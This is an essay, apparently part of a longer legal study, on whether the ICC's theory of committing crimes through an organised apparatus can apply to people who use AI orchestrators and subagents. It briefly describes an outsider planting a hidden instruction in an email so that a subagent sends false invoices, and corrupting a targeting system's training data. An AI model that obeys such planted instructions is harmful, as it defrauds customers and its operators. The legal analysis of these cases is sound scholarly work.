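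Morrison had a similar doubt about the second of the campaign's two operations. Ntaganda had commanded the first himself, but his superior, Kisembo, commanded the second. Ntaganda had trained soldiers, taken part in planning, sent ammunition and followed events by radio. Morrison thought it a stretch to call this essential to each crime, since Ntaganda probably could not have prevented the crimes. The majority agreed that the contribution must be to the crime, but replied that a leader can make it by helping to carry out the common plan.

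The requirement of an essential contribution also fits poorly with Roxin's theory. Adrian Fulford, a judge at Lubanga's trial, objected in 2012 that the requirement forces courts to speculate about what would have happened without the defendant. Morrison added that in most armed groups the commanders are as replaceable as the soldiers. Roxin had argued, against Eichmann's lawyer, that a replaceable official is still responsible. If so, Morrison wrote, asking whether the crime would have happened anyway "brings us nowhere". This objection has some force, because the more smoothly an apparatus replaces people, the easier it is to show that its members are controllable and the harder it is to show that any one leader was essential.

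The case of Dominic Ongwen comes closer to Roxin's chain of commanders. Ongwen was a brigade commander in the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group that had abducted him as a child, and he served under its founder, Joseph Kony. In February 2021 a trial chamber convicted him of 61 crimes, some of which he committed personally. It held that he committed the attacks on the camps for displaced people at Lukodi and Abok through the soldiers of his own brigade, who carried out his orders under a regime of violent discipline. He controlled these soldiers even though he took orders himself. For the forced marriages and the use of child soldiers, the chamber held him responsible together with Kony and other commanders, under a common plan to abduct women and children. The Appeals Chamber upheld the convictions in December 2022.

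The prosecutor accused the Kenyan politician William Ruto of committing crimes through a network of party figures, former police and soldiers, elders and people in the media, all from one ethnic community, during the violence after the 2007 election. In 2012 two of three pre-trial judges accepted that this network was a hierarchical apparatus. The third, Hans-Peter Kaul, saw "an amorphous alliance" that had come together for a particular purpose. In 2016 a majority of the trial judges ended the case because the evidence did not establish that the network existed. Even the judge who wanted the trial to continue found no proof of a strict hierarchy under Ruto's control.

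A company that trains an AI model and a customer who uses it for fraud would rarely count as co-perpetrators under the ICC's test, even though each controls something the fraud needs. A licence to use a model is not a common plan unless both sides know that crime is virtually certain to follow, and a developer with many thousands of customers seldom knows that about any one of them.

### Kony and Duterte

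Indirect co-perpetration survived the Ntaganda appeal, although the subtitle of Just Security's *The ICC Ntaganda Appeals Judgment* asked whether the judgment was the end of it. In November 2025 a pre-trial chamber confirmed charges against Kony in his absence, but he cannot stand trial until he is arrested. On 23 April 2026 pre-trial judges unanimously confirmed all the charges against Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC Court Sends Duterte Case to Trial* (2026).

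The Duterte case concerns 76 murders and two attempted murders of people the authorities suspected of using or selling drugs or of other crimes. The ICC's *Decision on the confirmation of charges against Mr Rodrigo Duterte* (2026) describes a hierarchy that he headed, first as mayor and vice mayor of Davao City and then as president. It describes police officers and paid gunmen in Davao, known as the Davao Death Squad, and a later "National Network" that worked in the same way across the country. Officials identified a victim, passed on the name or location, and often paid the killers a reward. CoverStory's *In The Hague, ICC lands one-two punch on Rodrigo Duterte* (2026) reports that the judges named at least eight alleged co-perpetrators, including two senators.

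The judges restated the requirements of a common plan and an essential contribution, and clarified two points. The prosecution need not show that everyone on the leaders' list of targets was attacked or killed, as long as carrying out the plan made murders virtually certain. This answers part of Herzberg's objection about the people who survived the Nazi killing programme, because the plan need not have been certain to kill each person. The defence had argued that Duterte could not have been essential to the killings because they continued after he left office. The judges called this irrelevant, since a leader can make an essential contribution at any stage, including when the plan is first conceived.

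They described control as "subjugating the will of the direct perpetrators", without mentioning interchangeability or automatic compliance in that passage. This is narrower than the test in the Katanga judgment, which does not require the leader of an apparatus to control anyone's will. The difference may matter at trial. Someone who kills for a reward has decided that the money is worth it, which looks more like instigation than subjugation. But a steady supply of gunmen willing to take the money is close to what Roxin meant by an apparatus.

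At the confirmation stage, judges ask only whether there are "substantial grounds to believe" the charges, a lower standard than proof at trial. As in the Kony decision, the judges held that they could confirm several forms of responsibility for the same acts and leave the choice to the trial judges. They accepted indirect co-perpetration, ordering or inducing, and aiding and abetting, so the control theory remains available as one of several options.

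### Judges against the theory

Four judges have rejected the control theory or its extension to organisations in separate opinions: Fulford and Van den Wyngaert in 2012, and Morrison and Chile Eboe-Osuji, both judges in Ntaganda's appeal, in 2021. They object mostly to the legal category. Morrison, for example, was convinced of Ntaganda's guilt and thought the sentence was right. He did not vote to overturn the conviction, partly because Ntaganda had known from the start which theory he had to answer.

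The critics' most practical complaint is that the Statute already covers leaders who give orders. The Duterte judges explain that, under sub-paragraph (b), a person in authority must instruct someone, in any form, to commit a crime or to do something that leads to one, and the order must directly affect what happens. Judges may infer the order from circumstances such as the pattern of the killings. Morrison considered ordering the obvious charge for Roxin's leader and called indirect co-perpetration an "invasive species" that had crowded out the alternatives. He and Eboe-Osuji also recommended sub-paragraph (d), which can cover people at every level of a criminal group.

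The judges who favour the theory reply that the difference between ordering a crime and committing it lies in who decides to carry it out. The trial judges in Katanga wrote that a person who instigates a crime, even from a position of authority, leaves that decision to someone else. Van den Wyngaert agreed that committing a crime through another person takes far more control than ordering it, and noted that ordering does not require automatic compliance. Morrison thought the difference was one of degree, which judges would assess differently. The Duterte decision gives his view some support, since the judges found the same body of evidence sufficient for both ordering and committing.

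The Court could probably manage without the theory when the subordinates are human soldiers. AI subagents would be a harder case, because the trial judges in Katanga confirmed that the ICC, too, holds an accessory liable only if someone else commits or attempts the crime.

Another objection, made by Fulford and later by Van den Wyngaert, is that the Statute does not rank perpetrators as more blameworthy than accessories. Some early decisions had assumed that perpetrators are worse, so that a mastermind had to count as a perpetrator to receive the right amount of blame. Van den Wyngaert saw no reason to think a foot soldier who takes part in a mass killing is worse than a general who aids it. Other courts have punished accessories severely. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two suppliers of the gas used in Nazi camps to death as accessories. In 2012 a special court sentenced Charles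 Taylor, the former president of Liberia, to 50 years for aiding and abetting crimes in Sierra Leone, and took his leadership position into account.

The trial judges in Katanga defended the theory but conceded that Article 25 contains no "hierarchy of blameworthiness" and that a perpetrator is not always more reprehensible than an accessory. They kept the control test because the article distinguishes people who commit crimes from people who contribute to them, and judges need some way of applying that distinction. This justification is weaker than the one it replaced, because it treats control as a way to sort cases and no longer as a measure of guilt.

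The remaining argument based on blame is that a conviction should describe what the person did. Morrison argued that the theory fails to do this, because it had put under one heading Ruto's loose network, a senior officer outside the direct chain of command, a mid-level commander and the men who did the killing. He preferred to describe a leader's role in plain words and reflect it in the sentence, which the Court's rules already require to match the person's culpability.

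Van den Wyngaert based her main objection on the article's wording. Sub-paragraph (a) refers to "another person", and she found no sign that the states that drafted it meant an organisation. Article 22 requires judges to interpret crimes strictly and resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favour, which in her view applies equally to forms of responsibility. The drafters had also left out planning, the form of responsibility that would have suited masterminds best. She doubted that anyone could have known that the article contained indirect co-perpetration before the judges announced it. The pre-trial judges had reached that conclusion partly by reading the "or" between acting jointly and acting through another person as "one or the other, or possibly both". She rejected that reading because someone who plans to succeed as a doctor, a lawyer or a business executive does not mean all three.

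She held instead that the leader must dominate the will of the individual executor, which requires a high degree of personal influence. An organisation's discipline could be evidence of that domination but could not replace it. She accepted that two people who together dominate a third are both perpetrators, but she rejected holding a leader responsible for an executor whom he neither influenced nor shared an intention with, merely because he had a common plan with the executor's commander.

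The Katanga judges also relied on the principle of legality, but drew the opposite conclusion from it. They argued that if the law must be foreseeable, the Court has to state how it tells perpetrators from accessories. They said less about the word "person", arguing that the drafters plainly had collective crimes in mind and that several people can serve as the means of a crime just as one can. They also treated control over an organisation as one way of meeting the test, which brings them closer to Van den Wyngaert than the dispute suggests. The two sides still disagree about whether an impersonal system can give a leader control over someone he has never met. The end of sub-paragraph (a) favours the majority, since it expressly allows the executor to be guilty. If the leader always had to subjugate the executor's will, there would be few fully responsible executors for those words to cover.

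Morrison's last objection was that Roxin's theory makes sense in a legal system with few forms of responsibility and automatically lower sentences for anyone who is not a perpetrator. The ICC has many forms of responsibility and no automatic reductions, so, he wrote, it "does not suffer from the problem that Roxin set out to resolve". Fulford and Van den Wyngaert had also warned that a court with a worldwide mission should not import one country's doctrine.

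The Katanga trial judges had already said that they did not rely on German law. They adopted the control test because it makes sense of Article 25 as a whole, and they would have needed some test even if no national court had adopted this one. Morrison's history is also only partly right. German law, like the law of Spain and most Latin American countries, does not give instigators a lower sentence than perpetrators. It does set a lower sentence for aiding, which mattered because West German courts so often treated Nazi officials as mere helpers. An ICC judge who classes a leader as a helper can still punish him as severely as a perpetrator.

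## Whether an AI subagent counts as "another person"

The Rome Statute covers crimes committed "through another person", and the German Criminal Code uses the similar phrase "through another". Like a human subordinate, a subagent receives an instruction in ordinary language and carries it out, but the law treats it as software. If this means a subagent is not "another person", the apparatus doctrine may be irrelevant to AI systems, because simpler rules already cover the people who use them.

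### The case against using the doctrine

The objection has five steps:

1. Roxin developed the apparatus doctrine to reach leaders whose executors are themselves guilty.
2. If no responsible person stands between the leader and the crime, the leader is a perpetrator without the doctrine's help.
3. An AI subagent is not a person and cannot be guilty.
4. Someone who uses a subagent to commit a crime is therefore either a direct perpetrator with a tool or an indirect perpetrator with something like an innocent agent.
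5. In either case the doctrine has no work to do.

Roxin's version of the doctrine depends on guilty subordinates. The ICC's version does not, but the doctrine is still unnecessary when the executor is innocent. For example, a general who tricks a soldier into killing is a perpetrator whether or not he controls an army.

The second step, Herzberg's point about the time bomb and the twelve-year-old, applies only if the person behind the crime has the state of mind that the crime requires. In variant A the sales director clearly has it, because they ordered the fraud. In variant B the director asked only for more revenue, and the subagents' lack of responsibility does not make the director guilty. The objection is that other rules already identify the human perpetrator where there is one, not that there always is one.

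### Can a subagent be guilty?

The criminal lawyers Gleß and Weigend give the fullest defence of the third step in *Intelligente Agenten und das Strafrecht* (2014). They consider whether learning machines, such as search engines and self-driving cars, could be persons, bear guilt and be punished.

In the tradition of Locke and Kant, a person can reflect on itself and understand itself as free. In a tradition going back to Hegel, a person is someone who can hold rights and duties in society. Gleß and Weigend argued that a machine that learns and surprises its makers still has no awareness of its own freedom and does not see itself as holding rights or duties. Guilt requires a conscience, meaning the ability to judge one's own past decisions by ethical standards. Anyone without one cannot answer a moral reproach, and society can only protect itself from them, as it would from a wild animal.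 Punishing the machine would also be ineffective, because the operator or an insurance fund would pay any fine, and wiping its memory, though it might look like an execution, would mean nothing to a machine with no will to live.

Gleß and Weigend limited these conclusions to the technology of their time. A current language model can explain why a false invoice is wrong and write an apology for it, so a court could no longer say that a model cannot answer a reproach. But the problem of punishment remains. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that if a court punished a single running copy of a model, the user could start another. If it punished the whole model, the sanction would fall on every other copy as well. He also doubts that a model's apology expresses remorse.

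Not everyone accepts the third step. Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, proposed three models of liability, the last of which holds the AI system itself liable. Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, illustrated this model with speeding, which requires no guilty mind, so the law might hold the program driving a car liable for it.

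If courts adopted that model, a responsible executor would stand between the human and the crime, and the apparatus doctrine would become relevant again. No such executor currently exists in law. Gleß and Weigend wrote that if a machine's decision one day counted as an autonomous act, it could break the link between the harm and the human operator. They would still let courts convict a negligent operator for as long as nobody can punish the machine, because otherwise no one would answer to the victim. The apparatus doctrine would offer another way to hold responsible a human who had ordered the crime.

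### Tool or innocent agent

The fourth step leaves open whether a subagent resembles the poisoned syringe or the nurse. Under Hallevy's first model, "perpetration via another", it resembles the nurse. In Kingston's summary, the law treats a child, a person without mental capacity or an animal as an innocent agent and holds whoever directs them liable, such as an owner who orders a dog to attack. In this model the AI system is the innocent agent, and its programmer or user is the perpetrator. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, an article for barristers in New South Wales, gives two examples from Australian law: someone who induces a young child to commit a criminal act, and someone who imports drugs through an airline.

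Counting a dog as an innocent agent shows how loosely this model uses the word "agent". A dog is not a person, and German lawyers would class it as a tool. If an animal can be an innocent agent, we can't tell from the term whether the intermediary has to be a person.

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, takes the opposing view. He cites several writers, including Ryan Abbott, Alex Sarch, Jens David Ohlin and Marco Sassòli, who consider indirect perpetration suitable for crimes committed using AI. He notes that the Rome Statute seems at first glance to support them, because it covers acting through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". A machine is never criminally responsible, so the clause could include it.

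The difficulty for Coco is that an AI system is not, or not yet, a person. In his words, it is not used "like an instrument" but "is an instrument". If a cyberwarfare specialist corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes hospitals, Coco holds that the specialist commits the crime directly, much as if he had pulled a trigger. Sassòli classes the same kind of case as indirect perpetration.

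Coco's reading of the text is better. Under the clause, the other person need not be responsible, but the wording still refers to "that other person". The clause has a use even if it excludes machines, because it covers crimes committed through deceived soldiers or children. The Statute also requires judges to interpret crimes strictly, which counts against extending the clause to machines.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, goes further and denies that a machine can perform a criminal act. For Hallevy, an act is a physical event, whether or not anyone willed it, so the movement of a robot's arm is the robot's act even when a human controls the robot remotely. Gaeta contrasts this with two older conceptions. The traditional one defines an act as a bodily movement that a person wills, and the other defines it as conduct with meaning in social life. She argues that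 current AI systems satisfy neither.

Gaeta, writing about unlawful attacks in war, concludes that an attack with an autonomous weapon is always the user's act. The Rome Statute's crime of attacking civilians consists of an act, directing an attack, and a circumstance, that civilians are its object. Whoever launches an autonomous weapon directs the attack, even though the weapon's software then selects the target. If the software fails and the weapon hits civilians, the user has still carried out the attack, as with any conventional weapon that misses. The remaining dispute is about the user's state of mind.

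This analysis fits the sales director fairly well. Sending an invoice is the act, and its falsity is a circumstance. The director started a system that sends invoices, so the invoices are the director's, and a court would have to establish what the director knew about them. The analysis would fit less well if the orchestrator had raised revenue by breaking into a competitor's customer database. An officer who launches a weapon intends to attack something, but a director who asks for more revenue may not intend to break into anyone's computer. Calling the break-in the director's act would then add little to the fact that the director started the program.

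Gaeta mentions that an American court convicted a Tesla driver whose car was in Autopilot mode when it crashed near Los Angeles in 2019, killing two people in another car. The automation apparently made no difference to the driver's responsibility, but Gaeta attributes this to the driver's duty to stay alert. The case is therefore less informative about someone who starts an orchestrator and leaves it to run.

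The three kinds of executor compare as follows:

| | Tool | Innocent agent | Responsible executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The poisoned syringe | The deceived nurse | The camp guard |
| Is it a person? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it be guilty of this crime? | No | No | Yes |
| The person behind it | Direct perpetrator | Indirect perpetrator | Instigator or joint perpetrator, or indirect perpetrator under the apparatus doctrine |
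| Source of control | Using the tool | Exploiting ignorance, fear or incapacity | Controlling the organisation |

### What German law means by "another"

The same question arises in German law with simpler software, such as botnets. A botnet is a network of infected computers that an attacker controls remotely, for example to flood a website with requests until it stops working. *„Mittelbare Täterschaft“ durch kompromittierte Systeme* (Teichmann, 2026) examines whether the attacker commits this crime "through another". The argument in favour is that the attacker steers the infected computers just as an indirect perpetrator steers a person who lacks capacity.

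Teichmann answers that a direct perpetrator can also act from a distance, so remote control does not establish indirect perpetration. Indirect perpetration normally requires another human being who does something relevant to the crime and has some deficit, such as a mistake, incapacity or fear. An infected computer is neither mistaken nor threatened, and the law does not address its prohibitions to computers. He concludes that the computers are tools and the attacker is a direct perpetrator. Gleß and Weigend reached the same conclusion for more sophisticated machines. In their view, a commander who deliberately uses a drone to kill civilians is a direct perpetrator, as is someone who programs a self-driving car to run over cyclists.

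Germany's constitution also limits how broadly a court could interpret the word "another". It requires a law to define an offence before anyone commits it, so courts may not extend criminal provisions by analogy to a defendant's disadvantage. Teichmann thinks that including machines would violate this rule, even for attack software that selects its own targets and obtains wider access rights by itself. Treating such software as a person, he argues, would only move the difficulties elsewhere.

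Coco thinks it makes little difference whether the human is a direct or an indirect perpetrator, and he is right about the verdict on a completed crime. Teichmann's analysis shows two ways the classification can still matter.

Whether subagents count as persons could affect when an attempt begins. Suppose the director in variant A types the order on Monday and the IT department stops the system before any invoice goes out. If the subagents were intermediaries like the nurse, a court might hold that the attempt began when the director set them to work. If they are tools, Teichmann would ask how close the victims came to harm. The attempt would then probably begin only when the first false invoice was about to go out, so the director might not yet have attempted fraud.

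The other concerns the people who supply the software. If the power to steer a machine made someone an indirect perpetrator, a prosecutor could more easily apply that label to whoever wrote the program or runs its infrastructure, even if the crime was not their own act. Teichmann warns that this would turn responsibility for a particular crime into a general responsibility for everything around it.

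Teichmann confines the apparatus doctrine to organisations of people. He denies that running with perfect regularity makes a program an organisation, and thinks that equating the two would empty an already disputed doctrine of its content. This seems right as a statement of the law, because the doctrine holds a leader liable for a crime carried out through a free executor, and there is no such executor if only software stands between the leader and the victim.

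### A tool that does not always obey

One reply to the objection is that a subagent is not a plain tool. Unlike a hammer, it may refuse to send a false invoice, or do something other than its task. Krook argues that AI agents are actors and no longer mere tools because they can plan, communicate and use other software, although he agrees that the law does not recognise them as having acts or intentions. Hallevy draws a similar line in *I, Robot- I, Criminal*, writing that there was no real difference between a robot and a screwdriver as long as people used robots as mere tools, and that the problem began when robots became thinking machines.

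On this view, comparing subagents to tools assumes the control that a court ought to examine. A person swinging a hammer controls where it lands, but someone who gives an order to 40 subagents may not control what they do. Roxin's conditions address whether such control exists, so they might serve as a test of it even if courts could not call the result indirect perpetration.

Such a test is unnecessary for the director in variant A. A person who succeeds with an unreliable tool is still a perpetrator, like Herzberg's terrorist with the time bomb. Suppose 39 subagents declined the director's order and one sent a false invoice, which the customer paid. The director would have committed that fraud, although an organisation whose members refused that often would not count as an apparatus in Roxin's sense.

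German law also has a separate rule for events that go off course. Under objective attribution, a court asks whether the defendant created a legally forbidden risk and whether that risk led to the harm. Teichmann applies this rule to a computer worm that spreads faster than its author planned. He distinguishes control before the launch, when the attacker sets the program's parameters, from control afterwards, when the attacker can still stop or adjust it. Someone who gives up later control remains a direct perpetrator, but giving it up may affect which consequences a court attributes to them and whether it finds that they intended them.

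A test of control is more useful when several humans have influenced the same tool. In variant C, the outsider used a hidden instruction to direct a subagent that belonged to the company, much as a botnet operator directs other people's computers. On Teichmann's analysis, the outsider is the direct perpetrator. The director was using the subagent at the same time, but for honest work.

Courts have already had to ask who was using a computer. Kingston describes a British case in which prosecutors accused a teenager of an attack that disabled a computer system. He argued that a Trojan, a malicious program hidden on his computer, had carried out the attack and erased itself before investigators examined the machine. The jury did not dismiss this as too far-fetched, and did not convict him.

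To decide who controlled an attack involving several people, Teichmann suggests asking who chose the target, the time and the intensity, who could have called it off, and who held the technical keys. These questions resemble Roxin's condition that the leader must have the power to command. In variant C, the answers would trace the false invoices to the email, not to the director's order. Interchangeability and readiness to act would not help, because they concern the executors, while the court has to choose between two humans. The reply therefore keeps only one of Roxin's conditions and uses it for a purpose he did not have in mind.

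### When the chain ends in hired people

The other reply concerns delegation chains that end with a person. Krook describes AI agents that receive a payment card and account details from their user and then hire people through freelance marketplaces such as Fiverr and Upwork. A platform called RentAHuman exists for this purpose. One listing from February 2026 sought someone to stand outside a Barcelona club and hand a Pepsi to the agent's user. Other listings involved taking photographs, attending meetings and assessing the quality of a high school in Haiti. Krook concedes that the platform is opaque and that some users call it a scam, so it is better evidence that agents can hire people than that they often do.

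If the orchestrator in variant A hires people to visit customers, present the false invoices and collect the money, the third step of the objection no longer applies, because people can be guilty. Whether these workers are guilty depends mainly on what they know.

A worker who believes that the repairs took place is an innocent agent. Krook cites the old English case of *Saunders and Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing about the poison, passed it to their child, who died. Only the husband was guilty of murder. Ordinary indirect perpetration covers the director in the same way. A worker who knows that nobody repaired anything is guilty of fraud, even though the instructions came from software that no court can convict. Krook adds that a worker who suspects a crime and deliberately asks no questions may also be guilty.

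Orchestrators can easily leave workers ignorant, because their function is to split tasks into parts. In one of Krook's examples, an agent divides the preparations for a terrorist attack into errands that are each legal, such as renting storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event. Krook calls the people who run these errands innocent agents too, but the term does not quite fit. The wife in *Saunders and Archer* handed over the apple that killed the child. Someone who rents a storage room has carried out no part of the killing and has only helped, without knowing it, to prepare an attack that still needs an executor.

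Workers who know the plan raise Roxin's original problem. A responsible person, whom nobody has deceived or threatened, stands between the director and the customer. The director is then a perpetrator only if joint perpetration or the apparatus doctrine applies, and is otherwise an instigator.

The doctrine can still apply with an orchestrator in the chain. If software can be a tool for committing a crime, it can also be a tool for passing on orders, like an army radio. Roxin also did not require the leader to know who would carry out an order. It would matter if the orchestrator had invented the fraud, as in variant B, because no human would have ordered the workers to commit it, though workers who understood what they were doing would still be guilty.

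Whether hired workers form the right kind of organisation is less certain. Teichmann thinks the doctrine could apply to some ransomware crime, in which criminals encrypt a victim's data and demand payment for the key. Interchangeable affiliates carry out the attacks, while a central group controls the infrastructure, the keys and the payments. But he notes that much online crime works like a market. Someone who only buys a standard service, such as time on a rented botnet, often lacks the mutual ties with the seller that would justify treating them as joint perpetrators.

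Freelance platforms have the same weakness. If one worker refuses to collect money on the false invoices, the orchestrator can offer the job to another, which makes the workers nearly interchangeable for the director. But the platform serves anyone who pays, and its workers owe the director nothing beyond the job they have accepted.

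## What counts as an organised apparatus

Criminal lawyers have tried to define what distinguishes an organised apparatus, such as an army or a secret police, from a group of workers hired one at a time through a freelance platform. Most accounts start with hierarchy, in which people lower down treat orders from above as binding. The organisation must also be able to keep working when individual members leave, die or refuse. Roxin also required it to be detached from the law, but the ICC's trial judges in Katanga and the German Federal Court of Justice did not.

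A diagram of who sends messages to whom is not enough to establish who is in command, as courts found when they applied the doctrine to guerrilla movements and militias. The same is true of a system with an orchestrator and 40 subagents, even though it seems designed to have a hierarchy and to exist independently of its members.

### Armed groups without a bureaucracy

The legal scholar Mark Osiel argued in 2009 that Roxin had assumed a rigid bureaucracy of the kind the sociologist Max Weber described, with the Prussian army as its ideal. The doctrine would then miss the irregular groups that fight in many civil wars. In *Sobre la “organización” en el dominio de la organización*, Ambos (2011) argues that Osiel is only partly right. Roxin never relied on Weber, and Weber recognised that leaders can rule through personal authority or charisma as well as through rules. Roxin's 1963 article also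 expressly included underground movements, secret organisations and criminal gangs, if they acted as a kind of state within the state and could carry on despite changes in membership. One of his examples was Murder, Inc., a group of contract killers who worked for American gangsters.

Roxin never drew the line between organisations that qualify and those that do not, though he admitted that someone had to. Ambos suggests separating state from non-state organisations, then dividing the non-state ones into formal apparatuses and informal groups. Only a hierarchy with enough replaceable members would qualify. A judge would still have to decide how many are enough, which was Herzberg's complaint about the Fujimori judgment.

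The size of an apparatus also depends on where one draws its boundary. Ambos describes the Colina detachment, which carried out the killings in that case, as a 38-member unit of the army's intelligence service. That service answered to an intelligence directorate and, above that, to the army's general staff. The directorate was responsible for Colina's operational plans and funding, while the national intelligence service, run by Fujimori's close adviser Vladimiro Montesinos, coordinated all intelligence work. Colina was a small group on its own, but together with the institutions that planned, funded and supplied its operations, it was part of a large hierarchy headed by the president.

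Peru's courts found it easier to treat Shining Path as an organised apparatus, although it was not a state body. Abimael Guzmán headed the two committees that chose the areas to attack and sent detailed instructions to lower committees. His lawyers argued that members of such a group, unlike soldiers or officials, have no duty to obey. The judges replied that Roxin had devised his theory for organisations outside the law, where obedience cannot rest on a legal duty. They were right, because the doctrine depends on whether people obey, and a legal duty is only one possible reason for obeying.

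The judges relied partly on the members' commitment to the movement's ideology. This is awkward evidence of control, since a person who kills for a cause has chosen it. But people who share a cause behave more alike than people attached to one charismatic leader, so their loyalty can help the organisation survive losing any individual.

Colombia's Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal created under the peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, reached a similar result on 26 January 2021. The case concerned the FARC's policy of kidnapping civilians and soldiers for ransom and political pressure. A central secretariat made the strategic decisions and coordinated regional blocs, which carried out the kidnappings. One of the eight accused had been a permanent member of the secretariat, and the others had commanded blocs. The tribunal classed the FARC as a military hierarchy and cited the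 ICC's 2008 decision in the Katanga case, which had cited courts in Peru, Argentina and Chile.

The ICC's pre-trial judges moved further from Roxin's model by accepting harsh training, including that of abducted children, as a source of obedience. Thomas Weigend suspected that they had sensed how poorly the model fitted Congolese militias and had filled the gap with facts from the case before them. Kony's army gives the judges' idea some support, because Kony secured obedience through strict discipline, threats and a reputation for supernatural powers, without any of the Nazi state's offices and paperwork.

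These adaptations change why members obey but keep the hierarchy. Orders travelled down recognisable levels in Shining Path, the FARC and Kony's army. Large-scale killing or kidnapping does not by itself prove such a hierarchy, even if it seems impossible to organise without control over the organisation. In the attack on Bogoro, for example, the crimes were real but the evidence did not show an effective chain of command behind them.

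### Three ways to connect agents

Companies connect AI agents in several ways, and the position of the person in command differs between them. In the arrangement closest to a military unit, an orchestrator passes the user's order down to subagents. The user of Anthropic's workflow tool can stop a run but not redirect it, so command consists of the goal typed at the start, any approval of the plan, and the power to stop the run.

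Other systems work by handoff. A customer writes to a general enquiries agent, which recognises a billing question and passes the whole conversation to a billing agent, which may pass it on to a refunds agent. Each agent decides what happens next and then drops out, so none oversees the whole process. The customer can address only the active agent. The person who wrote each agent's standing instructions and listed the transfers it may make controls the route, and usually works for the deployer.

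Agents may also hand off tasks to agents at other companies. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in 2025, lets them do this without revealing how they work internally. A company that sends a task this way cannot replace the other company's agents or rewrite their instructions, so it is more like a customer than a commanding officer.

In a peer network, agents read and write to a shared space, such as a message board, and pick up work without anyone assigning it. If the agents start sending false invoices, it may be impossible to locate the instruction, because the practice grew out of many small messages. Such a network resembles the loose alliance that Judge Kaul saw in the Ruto case.

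| | Orchestrator and subagents | Handoffs | Peer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assigns the work? | The orchestrator, from the user's goal | Each agent, when it passes the task on | Nobody |
| Does one agent oversee the whole? | Yes | No | No |
| Which human can direct at least part of it? | The user, through the goal, and the deployer, through the settings | Mainly the deployer, through the instructions and permitted transfers | Perhaps the deployer, through shared rules |
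| Closest human group | A military unit | A production line | A loose alliance |

The power to stop a crime is some evidence of command, but it does not by itself amount to Roxin's power to command. Somebody can usually switch off even a peer network, and a cloud provider can switch off a customer's agents without commanding them. Argentina's juntas could end the abductions and killings whenever they wished, and did so once the crimes no longer served them, but they had also designed the policy.

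An independent life is harder to identify in an AI system. In variant A, the sales director's 40 subagents exist only because of Monday's order and disappear when the run ends, whereas the Nazi state and the FARC existed before any particular order and remained afterwards. A single run is more like Roxin's excluded case of half a dozen criminals who come together for a purpose, except that the subagents do not even have personal ties. Only the script, the task templates, the access rights and the developer's service persist between runs.

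A company could also have a standing system that reads customer files and issues invoices every week, regardless of who is sales director or which subagents run. That would come much closer to an organisation that exists independently of its particular members. The number of subagents matters less than whether the company has built a lasting structure to which someone can give an order.

### The authority of an orchestrator's instructions

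Soldiers know from rank whose orders count, and AI companies set out something comparable in the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude distinguishes Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on the model, roughly the deployers) and users, and generally gives them decreasing levels of trust in that order. An AI agent can be an operator or a user. When Claude directs other agents, it acts as their operator or user, so a subagent should treat its orchestrator's task as a legitimate instruction.

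Authority runs only down the chain. Claude should treat instructions from an agent that does not occupy such a place as information to consider, not as orders it must follow. Under the constitution, authority also does not grow as it passes from one agent to the next. When an agent relays an approval it could not grant itself, the recipient should treat it as a report that somebody approved, and check it where the consequences could be serious.

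The 2025 versions of OpenAI's corresponding document, the Model Spec, rank instructions by source, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the deployer (called the developer), then the user's. Text in files, quotations and tool output has no authority by default, although someone with authority can grant it. The weight of an orchestrator's message therefore depends partly on how the software delivers it. If it arrives as a user's message, it should count as a user's request, while the same words inside a tool's output would be only information. Under either document, the hidden instruction in variant C should not have bound the subagent that read it.

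An orchestrator's authority is therefore borrowed and limited. The director cannot pass on authority to commit fraud, because neither company gives users that authority. In Eichmann's chain, by contrast, orders to commit crimes came from the top with the full authority of the state, and each level could pass them down with the same authority. The companies' documents state how their models should behave, but a subagent may still follow an order its developer would not want it to follow.

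Neither document produces a record that a court could use to trace an order. Tobin South and colleagues proposed one in 2025, building on the standards that let people log in to one website with an account from another. One digital credential would prove who the user is, a second would describe the agent, and a third would link the two and state what the agent may do on the user's behalf. A bank or a billing system could check the credentials before acting. An existing extension of these login standards can list successive actors, so the list could show that a subagent was acting for an orchestrator, which was acting for the director. But the earlier names in the list are only background information and do not affect decisions about access.

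Such records would establish who delegated access, when, and within what limits. Judges lacked that kind of proof in Katanga's case and could not determine who answered to whom. The records would be much weaker evidence of a criminal order. The director gives the orchestrator the same access to the billing system in variants A, B and C, so the credentials could be identical in all three. To tell the variants apart, the company would also have to preserve the goal the director typed and the tasks the orchestrator wrote from it.

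### Developer, deployer and user

In Ntaganda's army, one leadership trained the soldiers, disciplined them and sent them into battle. In an AI system, different parties usually perform these functions. The developer trains the model, including on what to refuse. The deployer chooses its tools, standing instructions and approval settings, and the user gives it a goal.

The developer has the most influence over how the model behaves in general, and can cut off a customer's access, but it does not choose the tasks or the victims. A developer that sells the same model to thousands of lawful businesses has not used its position to bring about the sales director's fraud, so it lacks the power to command in Roxin's sense. It would have that power if it trained a model to defraud people and deployed it.

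The deployer's role depends on how it configures the system. If the standing instructions tell every agent to bill for visits that never happened, whoever approved them commands that part of the system, and the users who later type ordinary goals may know nothing about the false billing. If the instructions are honest, the deployer has only supplied the means.

In variant A the user, a sales director, is in command. The director is like a brigade commander, who directs one part of an organisation but depends on others for resources. The IT department may have granted access to the mailbox and the billing system, and senior managers may have set the revenue target, but the director chose the crime and passed the order down the chain of command. An employee who only started the system on a goal written by someone else would be closer to a figurehead.

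Looking for a commander may overlook people in business whose decisions make a crime possible. *Crimes of Business in International Law* (2015) argues that prevailing readings of the Rome Statute largely rule out prosecuting them, and that these readings are unconvincing. It proposes asking instead who can make decisions that are significant for the violation. A deployer who decided to leave billing access open to every subagent could meet that test more easily than Roxin's, but so could many people who never wanted a crime, unless a court also looked closely at their state of mind.

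### Why Roxin excluded lawful companies

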